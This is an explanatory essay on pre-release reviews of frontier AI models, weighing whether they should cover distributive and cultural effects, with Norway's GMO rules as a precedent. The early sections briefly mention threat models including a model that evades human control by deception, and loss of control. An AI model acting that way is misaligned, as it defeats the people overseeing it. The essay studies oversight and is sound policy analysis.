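# Assessing the distributive and cultural impacts of frontier AI before release

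## What is reviewed before a frontier model is released

In a pre-deployment review, the developer, an outside body or a government assesses an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. Such reviews have become routine for the most capable models. Reviewers look mainly for ways a model could cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. They give much less attention to who gains and who loses from the model's use, or to how that use affects the way people speak, work and create.

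### Frontier models and the public-safety framing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn to answer questions, translate and write software by being trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026. In pre-release testing, it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers offer such models to the public as chatbots and to other companies to build into their own products, so a single release has many uses that the developer did not choose.

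The habit of treating these models as a matter of public safety owes much to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines frontier AI more narrowly than above, as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, and one that evades human control by deception. It proposes that developers assess such risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the decision on whether and how to deploy it on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information comes in.

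*Frontier AI Regulation* said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities of this kind. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that one of its models could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Large developers now routinely do much of what the paper proposed. Less influential has been its description of frontier regulation as one part of a broader policy portfolio that would also deal with AI's other harms and its benefits. The paper limited its topic to public safety, but did not argue that the rest mattered less.

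### Who carries out the reviews

The developer, which has the model first, does most of the review and publishes the results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. By December 2025, twelve companies had also published policies that set out in advance which dangers they test for and how they will respond (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). METR is an outside nonprofit that tests models in cooperation with their developers, and the firm Apollo Research does similar work. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

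Among governments, Britain and the United States have the most developed arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). It cannot compel companies to share anything, so its access is precarious. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

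The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its parent agency, NIST, described the work in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. As the title indicates, the evaluations emphasize national security. The centre has since been renamed, and its new name includes "Super Intelligence". It has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

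A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not made it public by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

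An outsider therefore cannot always learn what a government review examined, but the published evidence suggests that these reviews deal with subjects other than social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gathered developers' reports on the social effects of their models. It also looked at joint evaluations with the British institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

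### How a hazard review works

A hazard review starts from a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could lead to catastrophe. METR found that the most common threat models in the twelve companies' policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Two of the companies, Cohere and Nvidia, also list unlawful discrimination, which is about as close as these policies come to addressing how harm differs between groups. Laws have also begun to prescribe lists of hazards.

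The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of ability at which the danger is serious enough to call for new protections. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons.

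Evaluators then test the model. For biological risk, they may have specialists write questions and grade the model's answers, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices with a relevant task. They try to find the most the model can do, since a model that fails only because of poor prompting or its safeguards may still be dangerous when a more determined person uses it. For the same reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, as NIST explains.

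The evaluators compare the results with the threshold. The developer can go ahead if the model falls below it, but has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back if the model reaches it. Nine of the twelve policies commit the developer to halting deployment when a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version, and gave direct access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organisations it had vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards switch to a less capable model when a user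 asks about certain topics. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes the request was harmless.

Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues that CB-2 does not apply because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in testing and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 before.

All of this requires judgment. A few developers rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but most thresholds are written in words, and someone has to decide whether a set of test scores fits a phrase like "meaningfully help". Still, developers follow a definite procedure in which they name a harm, tie it to something measurable in the model, and specify what follows from the result.

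### Distributive impact, cultural impact and economic values

A model can stay below every threshold and still make some people's lives better and others' worse. *Distributive impact* is how the benefits and burdens of a release fall on different groups, such as occupations, income groups and countries. For example, developers commonly charge by the token, and Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that text in a language missing from a model's training can take more tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. If a set of documents comes to one million tokens in English and two million in another language, the English speaker pays $8 to have the model read them and the other user pays $16.

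A *cultural impact* is a change that a model's use causes in a group's values, language, customs or creative work. For example, a model that performs best in English may be sold in a region where most people speak another language. Solaiman and colleagues observe that such a model gives people there a reason to work in English and further excludes those who don't speak it. Such pressure can lead to homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what people write, make or think.

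*Economic values* are what a society prizes in economic life, such as paid work, craft skill and fair reward, rather than value in money. Suppose a publisher stops commissioning literary translations and pays its translators the same fees to correct a model's drafts. Their income is unchanged, but if they and their readers prized translating as skilled work, they have lost something that would not appear in earnings data.

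### Testing the model and studying its use

Solaiman and colleagues built their framework from workshops with some thirty experts, and it divides evaluations into two levels. A *base-level evaluation* tests the model itself, and an evaluator can run it before anyone uses the model. It covers seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A *society-level evaluation* studies what happens to people and institutions when the model is in use. Its categories are broader: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment.

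Distributive and cultural concerns appear at both levels, but the tests of the model supply only the beginning of the story.

| Concern | What a base-level evaluation can measure | What a society-level evaluation has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tokens that the same text takes in different languages | Who pays more, and who goes without |
| Language | Quality of the model's answers in each language | Whether speakers switch to a dominant language |
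| Values | A value profile: the model's answers to survey questions about values, compared with those of human populations | Whether users' own values shift |
| Work | The tasks that the model can do | What happens to jobs, pay and skills |

The gap is clearest in the entry on work. An economist who knows which tasks a model can do can calculate an occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that the model could do or speed up. Exposure does not determine whether employers will dismiss people, ask more of them, or lower their prices and hire. Solaiman and colleagues write more generally that studying wide-scale economic and labour effects largely requires imagining a system's possible uses first, and that fewer ready-made evaluations exist for these effects.

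*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems (2023)*, which proposes a parallel framework, notes that some effects may emerge only when a system is used at large scale. People may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it, and no test on a single user would detect this. Reuel and colleagues treat the two levels, the model and society, as interdependent. An evaluator can measure bias in a model's outputs directly, but needs a study of society to connect that bias with systematic discrimination.

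Hazards such as a biological attack depend on what people do with a model, and so do distributive effects. Hazard reviewers deal with this by using a capability as a proxy for the harm. If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, they need not predict which novice will try. No comparable proxy is generally accepted for effects on wages or languages, since the same programming skill could raise programmers' pay in one market and reduce it in another.

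The framework is also limited for this purpose because it defines social impact with a focus on harm. Distributive impact includes gains too, and a reviewer who counts only losses cannot say how a release distributes gains and losses.

### Three questions for a review

A pre-deployment review can ask whether a model is safe, whom it affects and how, and whether it is worth having. These questions need different kinds of answers. For example, a review could ask all three about a hypothetical model that gives competent legal advice at very low cost.

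In the hazard review, evaluators assess whether a model is safe by testing whether it can help with weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Even if it falls below every threshold, they have not yet learned how it would affect tenants, lawyers or courts.

Reviewers examine whom a release would affect and how. Tenants who could never afford a lawyer may gain a great deal. Junior lawyers may lose the routine work through which they learn their trade, and speakers of some languages may get worse advice at a higher price. Reviewers have to identify these groups and compare each one's prospects with a baseline of what would happen without the release. They then describe the effects and the uncertainties, without giving a verdict.

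Two people can accept the same description of a model's effects and still disagree about whether those effects are worth having, because one cares more about access to justice and the other about the future of a profession. Some of this disagreement can be expressed in numbers. Distributional weights, for example, count a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person as more than a dollar gained or lost by a richer one. But someone has to choose the weights, and it is not obvious that a developer's safety team or a national-security agency should do so.

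In practice these questions overlap. When Anthropic reserves the permissive version of a model for users it has vetted, it does so for safety, but it also determines which laboratories and security firms can use the model's full abilities. Such a decision has distributive consequences whether or not anyone assesses them. Should a review before release also examine whom a frontier model affects and whether it is worth having? And how could a reviewer answer these questions before the public has used the model?

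## Arguments for and against including distributive and cultural impacts

Philosophers and policy researchers have made most of the arguments for including distributive and cultural impacts in a review before release. Many of the arguments against doing so come from economics and law, where scholars have long disagreed about whether a rule made for one purpose should also redistribute income. Few of these writers had frontier AI in mind, so some of their arguments apply to a model's release only by analogy.

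### The aims of public policy

In *Beyond Risk*, Fourie (2025) argues that policymakers need a second assessment, covering benefits and broader social change, alongside the risk assessment. Fourie reasons that public policy has to protect people from harm, share resources fairly and widen people's opportunities, and that rules that address only risk serve only the first of these aims.

The first premise has a long history. Aristotle held that the city exists for the sake of the good life, and Thomas Aquinas, interpreting him, distinguished justice in correcting wrongs from justice in distributing resources. The modern version is the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its people can do and become, not by income alone. On this view, a model that gives sound medical advice to people far from a clinic benefits them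 even if nobody's income changes.

For the second premise, Fourie looks at the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's preparatory study listed six problems for the law to solve. He finds that only one, the danger that mistrust would slow AI development, concerns the loss of AI's benefits, and the Commission framed that problem as one of competitiveness.

His proposed assessment has fourteen domains, which he derived from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Seven concern capabilities, such as health, education and housing. The other seven concern opportunities, such as employment, innovation and gender equality. In each domain, assessors describe who would be affected and how, and then give three scores:

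domain score = significance × scale × likelihood

Assessors rate significance from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), scale from 1 (fewer than 10,000 people) to 5 (more than 10 million), and likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (almost certain). They add up the domain scores to get a total.

Assessors of the hypothetical model that gives cheap, competent legal advice might expect a moderate gain (+1) for between one and ten million tenants (4) and think it likely (3), which gives a score of 12 under socio-economic equality. They might also expect a significant loss (−2) for between 10,000 and 100,000 junior lawyers (2) and think it very likely (4), which gives −16 under employment. Each step up the scale for the number of people affected represents about ten times as many people but adds only one point, so the release scores −4 across these two domains even though it helps perhaps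 a hundred times as many people as it hurts.

Fourie asks policymakers to read the separate domain scores as well as the total, which he does not present as an objective measure. None of the fourteen domains covers language, customs or creative work, so a reviewer interested in culture would have to add to his list.

The best reply to Fourie's argument is that not every official has a duty to pursue all the aims of public policy. A fire inspector can check a theatre's exits without asking who can afford the tickets. Fourie accepts that no single law can capture all these aims, and he names other European laws that do more to promote benefits. His premises therefore support having somebody assess distributive and cultural impacts, but they do not show that this should happen in a pre-deployment review.

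### Influence before release, knowledge after it

Timing may be a reason to include distributive and cultural impacts in pre-release assessments. Before a release, the developer can still change the price, the languages that the model handles well, and who gets access first. Afterwards, customers build products on the model and employers reorganise work around it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall it. Anyone who wants to influence the effects of a release should therefore examine them beforehand, when changes are easier to make.

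Distributive and cultural impacts are hard to assess before release because nobody yet knows what they will be. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can control a technology in its early stages but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that AI may be the clearest example of this dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became visible only after wide deployment. Fourie himself concedes that accurately predicting AI's impact is close to impossible.

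*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience, mainly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is real but often milder than he described. Regulators coped well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as a novel engine emitting known pollutants. They also coped well with civil aviation, where technically competent organisations could build precaution into equipment and training.

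They had more trouble when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology. Even a simple response can make a forecast wrong. For example, when cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Loosely defined technologies, which according to the article include AI, were harder still.

Most distributive and cultural impacts are hard to foresee because they depend on people other than the developer. Whether junior lawyers lose their training depends on law firms, and whether people gradually switch to another language depends on schools, employers and families. But some impacts are easy to foresee. The developer knows the model's price, the countries where it will be on sale and the number of tokens a text takes in each language, so a reviewer can use these to work out who will pay more.

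*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one, and prefer decisions they can correct. For a frontier model, this might mean opening access in stages, keeping the older service running, and setting a date to check the effects. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests working out several possible futures early, including one in which nobody regulates the technology.

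Developers also release frontier models in quick succession, sometimes only weeks apart, so reviewers can learn from one release before they judge a later one. But wages and languages change much more slowly, so the evidence will usually be several models old. The case for early review is strongest for effects that follow directly from the terms of release. For other effects, it supports caution about commitments that are hard to reverse.

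### A say for those who bear the costs

One argument for including distributive and cultural impacts is that people should have a say in decisions that place heavy burdens on them, and that releasing a frontier model can be such a decision. For example, a junior lawyer who loses the chance to learn her trade because of a frontier model may object that a company changed her prospects without asking her, even though hazard reviewers don't look for that kind of harm. If both premises are right, a review that consults only technical specialists leaves out people with a claim to take part.

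Fourie defends a similar view, drawing on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that norms gain validity through a dialogue in which everyone affected has a voice. In Fourie's framework, independent experts, the system's developers and the affected people each complete the assessment separately, and policymakers compare the results. If developers give employment +1 and translators give it −2, policymakers know to investigate that disagreement. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society also notes that much work on AI safety omits community advocacy groups, though it does not specify their exact role.

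One objection is that ordinary competition routinely harms people without their consent. A new bakery may put the old one across the street out of business, and few people think the old baker deserved a hearing first. Defenders of consultation can answer that a frontier release is more like legislation, because one decision affects whole occupations in many countries at once. They can add that consulting people does not mean giving them a veto.

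The practical problem of whom to invite is harder. Fourie would prefer to invite everyone affected, which for a frontier model could mean hundreds of millions of people. His second choice is to invite organisations that represent them, but this favours groups that are already organised. Lawyers have professional associations, but most of the tenants who would gain from cheap legal advice have no organisation to represent them. A reviewer who relies on organisations could easily hear more about the losses than the gains.

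### The values in a list of hazards

Some critics dispute that a review confined to hazards is neutral. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not address critical questions. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats a model as part of a larger system of people and institutions. Lazar added in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) that designing and regulating frontier models wisely requires an ethics of frontier AI.

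Their position suggests that anyone who writes a narrow list of hazards has decided which losses count, and should defend that decision. The concept of safety does not determine where the list should stop, because experts stop in different places. The consensus report that CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises includes labour market disruption and market concentration among AI's risks. *Distribution*, a section of the textbook AI Safety Book, covers how AI's costs and benefits fall across society. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke in 2023 of a "full spectrum of AI risk" that included threats to individuals and communities, as Chen (2023) recounts in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits.

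A defender of the narrow list can accept all this and still argue for keeping it narrow. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI could kill a great many people quickly, and nobody could reverse it, whereas a government can retrain or compensate a worker who loses a job. OpenAI publishes the criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it.

These are good reasons for dealing with catastrophe first, but weaker reasons for leaving out everything else, because some cultural losses are irreversible too. A government can compensate a translator who loses work, but it can't pay to restore a language that parents have stopped teaching to their children. The argument about values concerns only which harms to prevent, so someone who wants the review to cover gains as well also needs Fourie's premise about the aims of policy.

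### Whether the effects belong to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question what anyone can learn by examining a model alone. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link, is itself an ordinary email. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and that most defences have to be in that setting too, such as filters that scan incoming mail.

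Their essay is mainly about misuse, but the reasoning extends to distributive and cultural impacts, which depend even more on employers, markets and laws. A reviewer who sees only the model cannot find effects that arise from the setting in which it is used.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the terms of deployment, and that it takes skill to tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They write that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Before release, a reviewer could therefore test whether a model gives worse legal advice in Tagalog than in English. Biological weapons are another example. The essay stressed that the hard part of making one is the laboratory work, not finding information, but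 Anthropic has since judged that one of its models could meaningfully help a person with basic training.

The terms of a model's release, including its price, customers and safeguards, are known at the time of the review. A reviewer who examines the whole release therefore has much more information than one who examines only the model.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would also help with a wider review. They want assessors to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. Assessing effects on wages or languages requires the same comparison. They also want outsiders to lead the search for misuse, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a problem that it cannot fix. A developer would likewise have little reason to investigate whether its model will halve translators' fees, since it could not fix that either.

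### Taxes and transfers

Even if reviewers could forecast the effects perfectly, many economists would advise them to ignore distribution, release useful models and leave compensation for the losers to the tax system. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made this argument about legal rules in general.

Their first premise is that redistribution through a legal rule discourages work as much as the same redistribution through income tax, because people care about what they keep in total. The second is that a redistributive rule also wastes resources in the activity it governs. It follows that the income tax can achieve the same redistribution with less waste.

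Kaplow and Shavell illustrate this with accidents. Under an efficient rule, people pay for the harm they cause, and each person's expected accident costs are $1,000. Suppose instead that courts charge rich people more than the harm and poor people less, so that someone with income *y* has expected costs of $500 + 0.015*y*. The rich then become too careful and the poor not careful enough. The government also taxes income above $10,000 at 20% and makes payments to people who earn less. Kaplow and Shavell bring back the efficient rule and adjust the tax so that each person's combined burden from tax and accident costs stays the same.

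| | Redistributive rule, original tax | Efficient rule, adjusted tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $0: tax | −$2,000 | −$2,500 |
| Income of $0: accident costs | $500 | $1,000 |
| Income of $0: total | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Income of $100,000: tax | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| Income of $100,000: accident costs | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income of $100,000: total | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average tax revenue per person | $8,000 | $8,250 |

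The tax rate rises to 21.5%, but each person is exactly as well off as before and has the same reason to work. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the government collects $250 more per person, which is the amount the redistributive rule wasted, and can use it to make everyone better off. By analogy, if a reviewer held back cheap legal advice to protect junior lawyers, tenants would lose more than lawyers gained. It would be better to release the model and compensate the lawyers out of the gains.

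*Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (Sanchirico 1997) identifies a gap in the argument that redistribution should be left to the income tax. Efficiency changes little near its maximum, so a small departure from the most efficient rule sacrifices almost none of it. If people differ in how a rule affects them, and not only in how much they earn, such a departure can make the result fairer, so some departure is worthwhile even alongside the best possible income tax.

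Fennell and McAdams (2015), in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics*, object to redistributing only through taxes. Passing a tax reform has political costs, they argue, and where these exceed the costs of changing other rules, redistribution outside the tax system may do more good.

Weisbach (2024) defends the original conclusion for the United States in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*. He argues that American taxes and transfers have become much more progressive over several decades. Even if they had not responded to inequality, he adds, a norm that let officials redistribute through legal rules would also let them favour the rich, and successive governments would undo each other's work. If one government's rules moved $10 billion to poorer people and wasted $1 billion, and the next government's rules moved $9 billion back and wasted another $1 billion, the two governments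 would together have shifted $1 billion at a cost of $2 billion.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, the economists Costinot and Werning use measured effects on wages to estimate how much policy should slow a technology down for the sake of equality. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that their estimate for the United States is a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Concern about distribution thus justifies some restraint, but not much. However, the estimate is based on industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and a model that can do a large part of office work may affect wages differently. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering technology in workers' favour is worth more where safety nets work badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering grow at first, but past a critical threshold they decline and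 the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

The argument for leaving redistribution to the tax system is weaker for frontier AI than for accidents in one country. If an American company's model takes work from translators in Manila and saves money for publishers in Chicago, no government can tax the publishers to compensate the translators. Transfers also can't make up for every cultural loss. Kaplow and Shavell agree that analyzing distribution may be important, because the people who set taxes need to know about effects they would otherwise miss. Their argument therefore counts against holding back a model on distributive grounds, but it supports finding out who loses and telling the finance ministry.

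### Adapting society to the model

Compensation is one example of a broader alternative that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation. The paper describes harm from an AI system as a chain: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and the harm has further consequences. Reviews before release act on the first two links, while adaptation acts only on the rest, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against the initial harm or remedying its consequences.

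Bernardi and colleagues argue that societies should put more effort into adaptation, because controls on a few developers become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million at least. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Controls also block beneficial uses along with harmful ones, since a model without knowledge of virology can help neither a terrorist nor a medical student.

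A court could avoid one harmful use of the legal-advice model by rejecting documents that no qualified person has checked. Free advice centres could warn tenants about common errors. Law schools could replace the training that firms no longer provide. Bernardi and colleagues mention job losses only in a footnote, where they note that compensation could leave displaced workers better off, at least financially.

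However, adaptation depends on forecasts as much as a release decision does. A law school can change its courses in time only if it knows what is coming, and an assessment before release is one way to find out. Someone also has to pay for adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that defences outside the model impose large costs on the rest of society, while developers profit from the beneficial uses. Whether developers should share those costs is itself a question about distribution. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and it complements a wider review in the same way.

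### Mandate, attention and delay

Another objection is that safety reviewers are experts in biology, computer security and machine learning, and nobody elected them to decide how a society should share its income. If such decisions need both expertise and authority, safety reviewers should not make them. *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules*, by Avraham and colleagues, notes that some legal scholars make a similar point about judges, who they think lack a tax authority's competence in redistribution. Weisbach agrees that American institutions are well suited to designing redistributive taxes but badly suited to designing redistributive legal rules.

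If reviewers lack the skill to assess these effects, a government can hire economists and linguists. If they lack the authority, it can pass a law, as Norway did when it made benefit to society part of its review of gene technology. Even without a law, reviewers can describe the effects and leave the decision to others. If reviewers ignore the effects, unelected people still make the decision, because the developer chooses the price, the languages and the customers.

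A wider review might also distract people from catastrophic risks. Expert time is scarce, and if the worst hazards matter most, the argument goes, reviewers should concentrate on them. The American testing centre, CAISI, already works on a small budget. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a related reason for modest aims, arguing that general rules for all uses of AI are probably impossible at present, while governance of frontier AI is more achievable.

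Past experience gives this worry some support. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, technology assessments and environmental impact assessments rarely guided decisions as their founders had hoped, and often turned into paperwork. Frontier AI reviews could also become paperwork if developers added fifty pages on society to each system card and nobody used them.

Assessing distributive and cultural impacts need not take anything from the hazard review if a separate team with its own budget does the work. The economists who study wages are not the people who test whether models can help with pathogens. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities between researchers of different outlooks, but finds that the outcomes they want from AI overlap considerably. The hazard review is most likely to be diluted where one small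 team has to do everything by one deadline.

Delaying a release also harms the people it would have helped. If two million tenants would each save $50 a month through cheap legal advice from a model, postponing its release by a month costs them $100 million. Bernardi and colleagues point out that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. When a model's benefits are large, an extra assessment that delays its release may do more harm than good.

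The harm from delay depends on how the review works. If assessors study prices and languages while others test for hazards, the release need not wait. They can also continue after the release, when there is more to observe. Judging how much harm a delay does, and whether it falls on tenants or on people who could already afford a lawyer, requires some estimate of who benefits from the model.

### Political control of values

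One argument is that officials should not test a model's values at all, because once reviewers measure those values, somebody may start to prescribe them. China already requires developers to test models against official values. The fear is that any government that can reject a model for its cultural effects will use that power to favour its own opinions, and that the next government will do the same with different ones. Weisbach's warning about legal rules also applies, since people who create a power for good purposes cannot choose who will hold it later.

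The best reply is that researchers can measure and publish a model's value profile without setting a pass mark. This would show readers whose opinions the model's answers resemble. The model has a value profile even if nobody measures it, because its developer shaped one in private through the choice of data and training.

This does not remove the danger, because a published profile gives a government a convenient target. The objection is much stronger when a licensing agency carries out the test than when a university does, because the agency can forbid a release. A university that publishes its methods can embarrass a developer but cannot stop the release.

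### Fact, institutions and value

Some of these disagreements are factual, and evidence could narrow them. Reviewers could publish forecasts of a model's effect on wages in a few occupations and compare them with actual wages two years later. A testing body that added social questions could record whether its hazard work slowed down. Economists can measure how much taxes and transfers offset losses from new technology, and the answer may differ between Denmark, the United States and Kenya.

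Others are about whether a safety agency, a finance ministry or a university should do the assessment, and which of them, if any, should have the power to stop a release. The answers depend on the country. Giving an assessor a veto might be reasonable in a country with independent courts but dangerous in one without them. The tax argument and the objections about mandate and political control largely belong to this group. They are mainly arguments against giving assessors power over releases, and they don't rule out an assessment that only informs.

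People would still disagree about values even if they agreed on the facts and trusted the institutions. They differ over how to weigh gains for tenants against losses for lawyers, whether those who lose from a release deserve a say in it, and how much attention to give a small chance of catastrophe compared with a likely loss of income. An assessor can show what would be lost under each choice, but cannot derive the right choice from the data.

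Whether reviewers can forecast distributive and cultural effects is an empirical question, but it matters even for an assessment that is only advisory. If their predictions are no better than a well-informed guess, a study before release will mislead the people who rely on it, and the money would be better spent on monitoring the effects after release.

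## What other fields learned from reviewing more than safety

Governments were reviewing new products for more than safety long before frontier AI existed. Norway has one of the longest records. Since 1993, its authorities have had to consider whether a genetically modified organism (GMO) is useful, sustainable and ethical as well as safe. Other experience comes from a European dispute over a milk hormone, environmental reviews that cover culture, and public bodies that decide which medicines to pay for.

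### Norway's five criteria

Norway is not in the European Union but follows many of its rules through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. When it adopted the EU's rules on releasing GMOs, which dealt with health and the environment, it added its own criteria. This was a deliberate political choice, according to *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO*, a statement by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (Bioteknologirådet, 2026). Gene technology was young, and people saw it as promising but also fundamentally new.

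*Socio-economic considerations in decision-making on LMOs* (Heide, 2012) lists five assessment criteria in the Gene Technology Act: health, environment, ethics, sustainable development and benefit to society. Officials may approve a release only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment, and they must then give "considerable weight" to social benefit and sustainable development. The ethics criterion comes from the Act's statement of purpose, under which people should make and use GMOs in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way. The Board advises on the wider criteria, the Environment Agency makes a recommendation, and the government decides.

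The Board published its first guidance on these broad terms in 2000, and parts of it went into a regulation in 2005. To judge benefit to society, assessors ask whether anyone needs the product, whether better alternatives exist, and whether it would create jobs or cause problems for existing producers. To judge sustainability, they ask how benefits and burdens would be divided between generations and between rich and poor countries. The Norwegian review therefore covered distributive impact from early on.

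Later guidance was more specific. *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (Myskja and Myhr, 2020) describes questions the Board wrote for assessing insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant plants. The questions cover farmers' living conditions and profits in the short term (under five years) and the long term (over twenty), their contract terms, local employment and seed ownership. A 2018 guide to social benefit draws on cost-benefit analysis but leaves hard cases, such as a useful but unsustainable product, to judgement.

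### From assessment to decision: maize 1507

The American company Pioneer engineered maize line 1507 to make a toxin against certain insects and to survive glufosinate ammonium, a weedkiller. In 2005 the EU authorised it for animal feed and industrial use. A product authorised under the EU's GMO directive is also legal in Norway unless the government prohibits it, so the Norwegian authorities had to decide whether to ban the maize.

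Norway's review of a genetically modified maize took about fourteen years, according to the Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017). The Environment Agency consulted the public in 2003 and 2004, and its predecessor requested new assessments in 2012. The specialists largely agreed on safety. Norway's scientific committee for food safety found the maize essentially identical to ordinary maize apart from the new traits, and the Food Safety Authority supported that finding.

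The advisers disagreed on the wider criteria. In 2013, 15 of the Board's 19 members recommended a ban. They saw no benefit to Norwegian society and thought that such crops increased the use of weedkillers. They also saw an ethical problem in importing grain from farms that used glufosinate, a weedkiller Norway considered too dangerous for its own farms. It had left the Norwegian market in 2008 because of its effects on health and the environment. In 2016 the Environment Agency applied the same criteria and found nothing that would justify a ban.

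The ministry sided with the Board in June 2017. It accepted that the maize posed no increased risk in Norway, but considered the ethical objections sufficient on their own. Its evidence of Norwegians' moral views came from consultation responses, consumer surveys and the efforts of farming groups and supermarket chains to keep GMOs out. This evidence also mattered legally, because world trade rules allow import bans that protect public morality.

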